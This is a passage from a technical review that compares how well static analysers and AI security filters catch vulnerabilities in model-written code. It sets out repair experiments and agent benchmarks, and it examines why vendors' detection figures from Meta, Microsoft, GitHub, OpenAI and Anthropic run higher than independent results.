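4. **Silenced:** the alert is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
5. **Solved:** the alert is gone, and the program works and is secure.

| Outcome | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1 (1%) | 15 (5%) | 64 (18%) |
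| Silenced | 9 (8%) | 20 (6%) | 28 (8%) |
| Broke | 24 (23%) | 51 (16%) | 32 (9%) |
| Already broken | 12 (11%) | 30 (9%) | 10 (3%) |
| Did nothing | 60 (57%) | 204 (64%) | 220 (62%) |

DeepSeek solved twice as many cases as it broke, while both Qwen models broke more than they solved. The larger Qwen model has five times as many parameters as the smaller one but did only slightly better, so size alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's advantage. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another company, and the experiment can't separate these factors.

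A scanner would count both solved and silenced cases as repairs. For DeepSeek, 28 of these 92 cases (30%) were still insecure. For Qwen2.5-72B, 20 of 35 (57%) were still insecure.

The "silenced" label depends on the whole program, so a correct repair counts as silenced if the program has another, unrelated weakness, even though the model didn't hide the flaw. The number of solved cases is therefore a minimum.

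### DeepSeek's gain, and what else could explain it

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. The model broke some programs, so the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%, but this was outweighed by a rise in the share judged secure, from 54.3% to 77.6%. FDSP with Bandit did slightly better than Steering, with 66.2% of programs both working and secure.

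Self-Refine reached 63.5% without any analyser, so much of the gain may come from prompting the model about security again rather than from the content of the alerts. Steering produced 1.7 times as much output as the unguided model, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. However, it ran Semgrep after every line, so a program that normally took two seconds to generate took about 19.

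Wu and colleagues tested four recent models with a plain request for secure code, which Lunghi and colleagues did not try. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks ranged from filling in a function to rebuilding a project's source files, and Wu and colleagues used hidden tests to check whether the code worked and whether it was secure. They then added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

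| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

The reminder helped three of the models more than any analyser-guided method helped in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment used different tasks and models. Security alerts also remind a model that security matters. A fair test of a filter that returns its alerts to the model therefore needs a comparison group that gets such a reminder but no alerts. Otherwise, the filter may get credit for an improvement that a one-sentence reminder could have produced.

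### Other sources of feedback, and agents in whole repositories

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of security feedback on 119 tasks in five languages. GPT-5.4-mini revised its code over five rounds, and hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and was secure. The first three sources were CodeQL, a language model that read the code, and security tests that a model wrote along with their expected results. The fourth was the researchers' own system, FALCON, which has a model write attack scripts, runs them against the program, and judges from the program's behaviour whether an attack succeeded.

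| Source of feedback | Gain by its own count | Gain in the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Security tests written by a model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The language model's verdicts wrongly indicated a large improvement. In a separate check with similar models, judges that read source code flagged about 70% of insecure cases but also about half of the secure ones, so many of the cases GPT-5.4-mini flagged may have been false alarms.

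CodeQL is an exception to the pattern on RiskyPy because its own count slightly understated the real gain, though that gain was only eight tasks. The four runs also started from different programs, so comparing the rows is less reliable than comparing the code before and after each run.

Agents that work in whole repositories can make more kinds of mistakes because they have to fit new code into an existing project. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features that human programmers once implemented with a vulnerability in open-source Python projects. An agent has to implement each feature again without being told about the flaw. The best setup, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure.

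Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of extra security advice. When the agent first had to list the weaknesses that might be relevant, the number of working, secure solutions rose from 22 to 27, but the number of working solutions overall fell from 106 to 93. When the researchers told the agent which weakness to avoid, it produced 28 working, secure solutions. A gain of five tasks is weak evidence of improvement. Even if five tasks had improved and none had got worse, chance would produce a split this one-sided about 6% of the time under McNemar's test, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

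These gains are smaller than those from Wu and colleagues' reminder. The models were older, and the original prompt already included a general security reminder, so there was less to gain from another.

Le and colleagues ran a test on SusVibes that comes close to measuring an output filter on agents. FALCON checked each proposed change before the agent could finish. If an attack succeeded, FALCON returned it to the agent so the agent could repair the code, up to five times. The results are averages over three agent frameworks.

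| Model | Working, without → with FALCON | Working and secure, without → with FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1% → 46.6% | 12.4% → 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% → 71.0% | 20.3% → 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% → 63.6% | 19.0% → 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% → 82.6% | 20.8% → 24.9% |

All four models improved on both measures, so the security gains did not come from broken code. The gains are modest, at three to five points, and even the best result leaves about three quarters of the tasks without a working, secure solution. Some of the improvement may come from the extra rounds of work, as with Self-Refine. A fairer comparison would give the other agents the same number of extra rounds without FALCON's findings.

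### Looking for evidence in released software

Benchmarks can't measure how many vulnerabilities get past a filter and are later found in real products. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which traces published vulnerabilities back to code written by AI tools, lists 78 CVEs from May 2025 to 24 March 2026. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

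The list does not show whether a filter had checked the code, so a filter may have missed the flaw behind a CVE or never inspected the code. It also omits the number of flaws that filters stopped, which a tester would need to calculate recall. The monthly rise could come from more AI-written code, more thorough searching or a few projects that report many flaws. Five of the ten most recent entries concern one project, OpenClaw.

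Tracing code to an AI tool is difficult too. According to *Agent or Human?* (2026), researchers usually identify an agent's work by its signature, such as a bot account or a line in the commit message that credits the tool. They can miss code without a signature, and people often revise an agent's code after it's added to the project. Even a clear signature wouldn't show which security checks were on.

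Comparing projects that use a filter with projects that don't could also mislead, because the two groups may do different work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found, for bugs in general, that people's bug fixes followed agents' commits less often than chance would predict. The researchers think this is more likely because developers mostly give agents maintenance and bug-fixing work than because agents write unusually reliable code. Similarly, teams that install a security filter may have been more careful to begin with.

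A company could avoid this problem with a staged rollout, switching the filter on for a random half of its projects and later comparing the vulnerabilities found in each half. This would also capture effects that build up over time, such as agents copying a flaw that the filter missed. None of these field studies reports such a rollout or counts the vulnerabilities that escaped a filter. Vendors may have this information, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how output filters affect released software.

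Such a trial would have to be large because vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose 1% of pull requests introduce a vulnerability without the filter and 0.5% do so with it. The company would need about 4,700 pull requests in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. It would also need a method that doesn't depend on the filter to find the vulnerabilities in both groups.

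## Why vendors' figures run higher than independent results

Companies that make security filters report that their tools catch 79% or 92% of flaws, or cut vulnerable results by 90%. Independent tests on generated code have mostly given lower figures. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, for example, CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep 54%.

These figures mostly describe different products, so the gap doesn't show how inaccurate any one company's figure is. The conclusions a figure can support depend on what the company counted, which code it used and who decided what was vulnerable.

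### Meta's 96% precision and 79% recall

In 2023, Bhatt and colleagues at Meta tested the Insecure Code Detector, the rule library behind Code Shield. They took 50 model-written completions for each of eight programming languages, about 400 in total, labelled each one by hand as secure or insecure, and compared the labels with the detector's results.

Meta had built the prompts for these completions with the same detector, which first searched open-source code for insecure practices. Some prompts gave the model the ten lines before a flagged passage to continue. For the others, a language model turned the flagged passage and the code around it into a written instruction. Every prompt therefore came from code that one of the detector's 189 rules had flagged.

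The sample favours weaknesses that the detector has rules for, although the test wasn't fully circular, because people supplied the labels, and the detector missed 21% of the insecure completions. If no rule covers missing permission checks, for example, such a flaw could enter the sample only by accident. A detector that catches 79% of insecure code in the classes it covers and nothing in other classes has an overall recall of about 40% if the covered classes make up half of all insecure code.

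Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many of the labelled completions were insecure, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The detector flagged about 30% of completions across the whole benchmark. At that rate, it would have flagged 120 of the 400 labelled completions, about 115 of them correctly, and missed 31 insecure ones. The margin of error for recall would then be about 7 points overall and about 19 points for a single language.

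On the same estimate, the detector wrongly flagged only about 2% of the secure completions. However, the 96% precision depends on more than a third of the sample being insecure. If only one completion in 100 were insecure, precision would be just under 30%.

Meta doesn't seem to have repeated the measurement. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan et al., 2024) describes the labelling in almost the same words and gives the same two figures. It also credits Code Shield with "an accuracy of 90%" without explaining the source. The estimate above implies 91% accuracy, so the 90% may be the old measurement in another form. An online summary of the LlamaFirewall paper (Chennabasappa et al., 2025) repeats the 96% and 79% and credits them to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. Meta's current documentation covers the filter's speed and scope but not its precision or recall. The figures are therefore three years old and describe the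 rule library, not the two-layer filter that Meta released in 2024.

Bhatt and colleagues at Meta said their result wasn't perfect but was good enough to evaluate a model's overall tendency to write insecure code. A filter needs to be more accurate than that, because it has to be right about each piece of code.

Other researchers have since used the detector to decide which code is secure. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), which presents a method for making models write safer code, uses it this way and cites the 96% precision. But precision measures how often flagged code is insecure, and the study relies on unflagged code being secure, which depends on the detector's recall. On the estimate above, 31 of the 280 unflagged completions (11%) were insecure.

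Testing Code Shield on Meta's own benchmark would be circular because both use the same detector. The benchmark uses it to label completions as insecure, and Code Shield uses it to block them. The measured share of insecure code would fall to almost zero even if the detector missed most real flaws.

### Microsoft's 90% reduction

Chan and colleagues at Microsoft report that their detector reduced vulnerabilities in generated code by up to 90%. The same detector found 63% of the hand-checked vulnerabilities in their other test.

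The 90% figure comes from a test with 40 scenarios, each an unfinished program designed to invite a particular weakness. Twenty-nine were the Python scenarios from Pearce and colleagues' study of Copilot, and 11 were new ones in JavaScript. Four language models completed each program 25 times. The detector removed the completions it judged vulnerable, and CodeQL checked the code with and without this filtering. A scenario counted as vulnerable if CodeQL found a flaw in at least one of its completions.

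| Model | Vulnerable scenarios, no filter | Vulnerable scenarios, with filter | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 71% |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 19 | 74% |
| code-davinci-002 | 24 of 26 | 7 of 20 | 62% |
| text-davinci-003 | 21 of 27 | 2 of 24 | 90% |

The 90% reduction is the best of the four results. For all the models together, the vulnerable share fell from 77 of 85 scenarios to 16 of 70, a 75% reduction. The best result would also have been 84% if just one more scenario had stayed vulnerable.

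The detector was trained on code that CodeQL had flagged. All 11 JavaScript scenarios came from CodeQL's documentation, and at least 14 of the Python ones from CodeQL's material. CodeQL was then used to classify completions as vulnerable or not. The test therefore doesn't count flaws that CodeQL can't recognise, and the detector probably hasn't learned to recognise them either.

The result is therefore good evidence that the detector imitates CodeQL on short examples. That is useful in an editor, because the detector returns results within milliseconds and can process unfinished code. But the experiment didn't test it on unfinished code, because the researchers excluded every completion that CodeQL couldn't analyse due to syntax errors. Even before filtering, 13 of the 40 scenarios had no usable completion from text-davinci-003, and 33 had none from CodeGen.

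Another 15 scenarios dropped out after filtering, presumably because the detector had removed every usable completion. Excluding them made the reduction look slightly smaller, since a scenario with no code left has no vulnerable code either. But it also hid that the programmer would have received no usable suggestion in those scenarios. The results don't show how many secure completions the detector removed, so a filter that deleted nearly everything could have scored well.

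The test was harder for the detector because a scenario still counted as vulnerable if it caught 24 vulnerable completions and missed one.

The paper also reports a reduction for Microsoft's VS Code extension, given as 80% in the introduction and 89.64% later. The researchers compared the detector's flags with CodeQL's findings but don't describe checking whether programmers changed the flagged code. The higher figure is very close to the 90% of CodeQL's findings that the detector could flag, so it may be the same measurement. It would equal a real reduction in those flaws only if programmers had fixed every one the detector flagged.

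### Codeium's three tests of Copilot's filter

GitHub gave no detection rate when it announced Copilot's filter in February 2023, although it gave figures for other improvements in the same announcement, such as a 4.5% reduction in unwanted suggestions. It said only that the filter let Copilot quickly block insecure patterns and replace them, which could be true of a filter with almost any recall.

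Codeium, which makes a competing coding assistant, tested the claim in November 2023. Its post, *GitHub Copilot’s Security Filters Don’t Work* (2023), is now on the website of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Codeium tried one case from each of the three classes GitHub had named. Copilot wrote a database query open to SQL injection and code that let a visitor reach files outside the intended folder. For the third case, Codeium put a random key in an open file, and Copilot repeated the key in another file.

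The test shows that simple examples of all three weaknesses could get past the filter, but not how often this happened. Even if Codeium had picked the cases at random, a filter that caught half of all insecure suggestions would miss all three 12.5% of the time. Codeium chose the cases itself and doesn't report how many others it tried. It also had a commercial reason to publish the filter's failures, though it admitted that its own product "doesn't do a whole lot better".

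Copilot's design makes it hard for outsiders to count what the filter catches. Suppose the model writes 100 insecure suggestions and the filter replaces 80 of them with secure ones. The only insecure suggestions a tester sees are the 20 that the filter missed, and these don't show how many it caught. To estimate recall, the tester would need a record of what the filter blocked or access to the same model with the filter off.

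Majdinasab and colleagues' larger test of Copilot had no unfiltered version of the same model for comparison, so we can't calculate the filter's recall from it either.

A more recent comparison between competitors has a similar conflict of interest. In 2026, Qodo, which sells a code reviewer, reported that its product beat Anthropic's by 12 F1 points. Qodo's own research team had designed, built and validated the benchmark, so one of the competitors decided what a good review should find. The result may still be correct, but the benchmark covers code review in general, so it doesn't show which product finds more vulnerabilities.

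### OpenAI's 92% and its falling false positive rates

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, from October 2025, describes an AI agent that searches code repositories for vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported that the agent found 92% of the known and artificially inserted vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" repositories. The announcement doesn't give the number or types of vulnerabilities, the number of false alarms, or the rule for deciding whether the agent had found a vulnerability.

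The precision of the 92% figure depends on the sample size. If the agent found 23 of 25 vulnerabilities, its true recall could plausibly be between 75% and 98%. If it found 230 of 250, the range would be 88% to 95%.

The mix of known and inserted flaws also affects the result, because inserted flaws can be easier to find. If 80% of the flaws were inserted and the agent found all of them, it must have found only 60% of the known ones. Some of the known vulnerabilities may also have been in the training data of GPT-5, the model the agent uses.

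Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it, which should reduce false alarms. But its 92% recall is the share of the test's flaws that it found, so the figure doesn't measure how many of its reports are false alarms.

OpenAI later renamed the product and gave new figures in *Codex Security now in research preview* (March 2026). During the trial period, false positive rates fell by more than 50% across all repositories, and findings with exaggerated severity became more than 90% less common. In one case, "noise" fell by 84%.

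None of these figures comes with a starting rate. Halving the share of alerts that are false could mean going from 80% to 40%, which would still waste a lot of reviewers' time, or from 10% to 5%, which would be very good. The 84% comes from a single case, presumably one of the best. OpenAI also doesn't define its "false positive rates on detections", which could mean the share of alerts that are false rather than the share of secure code that the tool flags.

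Over 30 days, the product scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI presents the low share of commits with critical issues, under 0.1%, as a sign that the product finds serious problems without overwhelming reviewers. The low share means reviewers get few critical alerts, but it doesn't show whether those alerts are correct or how many flaws the product missed.

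OpenAI also lists vulnerabilities that the product found in public projects, including 14 that received CVE numbers. These are evidence that the product can find real vulnerabilities, but they don't measure what share of vulnerabilities it detects.

### Anthropic's 500 vulnerabilities and 1% of findings

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Some had gone unnoticed for decades despite expert review. Anthropic was still sorting and disclosing the findings. VentureBeat reports that each candidate went through internal and external security review before disclosure.

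This is strong evidence that the model can find flaws that people and earlier tools had overlooked. It doesn't establish the model's recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed in the same code. Finding 500 vulnerabilities would be a recall of 83% if the code contained 600, but only 10% if it contained 5,000. The count also leaves out how many candidates turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, presents the count of 500 vulnerabilities as part of the research behind the product. But the 500 came from a research team's work, which may have involved more computing time and expert attention than a customer's routine scan. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Anthropic claims to find vulnerabilities that traditional static analysis misses. Many of the 500 probably fit that description, but measuring how much the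 model adds would require running the traditional tools on the same code and comparing the results.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, introduces a reviewer for pull requests and reports that Anthropic's engineers, who had used it for months, marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That amounts to 99% precision only if engineers marked every wrong finding. If the reviewer produced 1,000 findings, 90 of them wrong, and engineers marked one in ten of the wrong ones, the marked share would be 0.9% but precision would be 91%.

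Engineers can easily pass over a wrong finding without marking it as wrong. According to Anthropic's product documentation page *Code Review*, findings don't approve or block a pull request, so an engineer who disagrees with one can merge the code anyway. Some engineers may do that, and others may accept a plausible finding without checking it carefully.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer flagged issues in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. The reviewer looks for all kinds of bug, so these figures don't show how many security flaws it found or missed.

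### How the choice of sample changes CodeQL's recall

Commercial interest doesn't explain all high figures, because academic researchers also get very different results for the same tool. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reported 90.5% recall for CodeQL on generated code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of vulnerabilities, and Firouzi and Ghafari found that it missed 66%.

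The 90.5% comes from 40 programs that the researchers checked by hand. They chose 20 that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it had passed. Nineteen of the flagged programs and two of the passed ones were vulnerable, so recall in the sample was 19 / 21.

In normal use, a scanner usually passes more code than it flags. Suppose CodeQL flags 100 of 1,000 programs, with the same error rates as in the sample. Then 95 of the flagged programs are vulnerable, and so are 10% of the 900 it passes, or 90 programs. Recall is 95 / 185, or 51%. The balanced sample was a reasonable way to check both kinds of verdict, but recall on that sample is not a good estimate of recall on all of the code. The 10% is uncertain, since it comes from two misses in 20 programs.

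The choice of which weakness classes to test can hide a tool's misses completely. *SecDrift* (2026) tested generated code with Bandit and Semgrep and found six classes in which neither tool raised an alert. Reviewers then read 15 programs from each class. Every program in two classes was secure, but 14 of the 15 cross-site scripting programs and seven of the 15 weak cryptography programs were vulnerable. A vendor that tested its tool only on classes where it raises alerts would leave out cross-site scripting and not count those 14 misses.

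Selection also raised the recall of Bandit and Semgrep on RiskyPy, where it was as high as the vendors' figures, though the researchers weren't selling either tool. Lunghi and colleagues add that even their recall figures overstate what alerts can fix. A flagged program may have a second weakness that the analyser doesn't report, so removing the first may not make the program secure.

Researchers who test a system they built can have the same problem as vendors. PRGuard's lead over CodeRabbit, for example, came entirely from vulnerabilities that Chen and colleagues had found with PRGuard.

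Excluding code that a tool can't process also raises the tool's score. If Lipp and colleagues had left out the Binutils programs, which CodeQL never finished analysing, the total would have fallen from 192 vulnerabilities to 133, and CodeQL's recall would have been 1.44 times as high even though it found the same vulnerabilities. Counting the failures makes sense for someone who needs to scan Binutils, but excluding them is more informative for someone whose projects CodeQL can process, as long as the report discloses the exclusion.

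Tuning is harder to judge because it can produce a real improvement, as it probably did for SonarSource on the OWASP Benchmark. OpenAI's comparison of "the same repositories over time" doesn't show how far the gains carry over to other code. If Codex Security adapted to what matters in those projects, their owners do get fewer false alarms, but a new customer might not, just as Han and colleagues' tuned rules failed on new tasks.

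### Licence terms and missing results

Some commercial software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. People often call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's product performing poorly. It's unclear how many current AI security reviewers have such a clause in their terms.

A clause that lets a vendor decide which test results are published can raise the published average even if every published result is correct. Suppose five teams test a product and measure recall of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. If the vendor allows only the two highest results to be published, the published average is 65%, while the average of all five is 50%.

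Researchers can deal with such a restriction by publishing results without naming the product. The best analyser in Lipp and colleagues' comparison was a commercial product that they left unnamed, so readers can't compare its results with its maker's claims. Researchers can also test only free tools, as Li and colleagues and Charoenwet and colleagues did, though licences may not be the reason, since free tools also cost less and are easier for others to rerun. Either way, independent evidence covers free analysers much better than the commercial products whose makers publish the highest figures.

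### When independent tests understate a product

Vendors can reasonably object that independent tests often don't use a product as its makers intended. Amro and Alalfi tested Copilot's code review with no special configuration or tuning, to approximate what a typical developer would see. That is sensible if most developers keep the default settings, but the results are less informative about how well the tool works for a security team that has spent weeks adapting it to its own code.

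Their test also shows that results can depend heavily on which feature a researcher picks. Copilot's reviewer skipped an Android configuration file because it didn't support the file type, but Copilot's chat feature detected vulnerabilities when the researchers asked it to review the same file. A low score for the reviewer therefore partly reflects which file types it supported, not only what the underlying model could recognise.

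Testing on small, separate programs puts some products at a particular disadvantage. Codex Security first builds a description of what a system does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. According to OpenAI, it can also check suspected flaws in a running copy of the system if the customer provides a suitable environment, which reduces false alarms further. Neither step has much to work with in a benchmark of single files. In a large project, the same product would have more evidence but also more code to search, so it might do better or worse.

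Some test code is also harder than average to scan. Firouzi and Ghafari chose programs that GPT-4o had already criticised and revised, because earlier research had found that this technique produced the most secure code. The remaining flaws may have been less obvious than those in first drafts, where CodeQL and Semgrep might have caught a larger share.

Products also change faster than researchers can publish. Amro and Alalfi published their results in September 2025, seven months after the preview they tested. Vendors' figures go out of date too, but a vendor can test a new version before release, while outside researchers usually have to wait for access.
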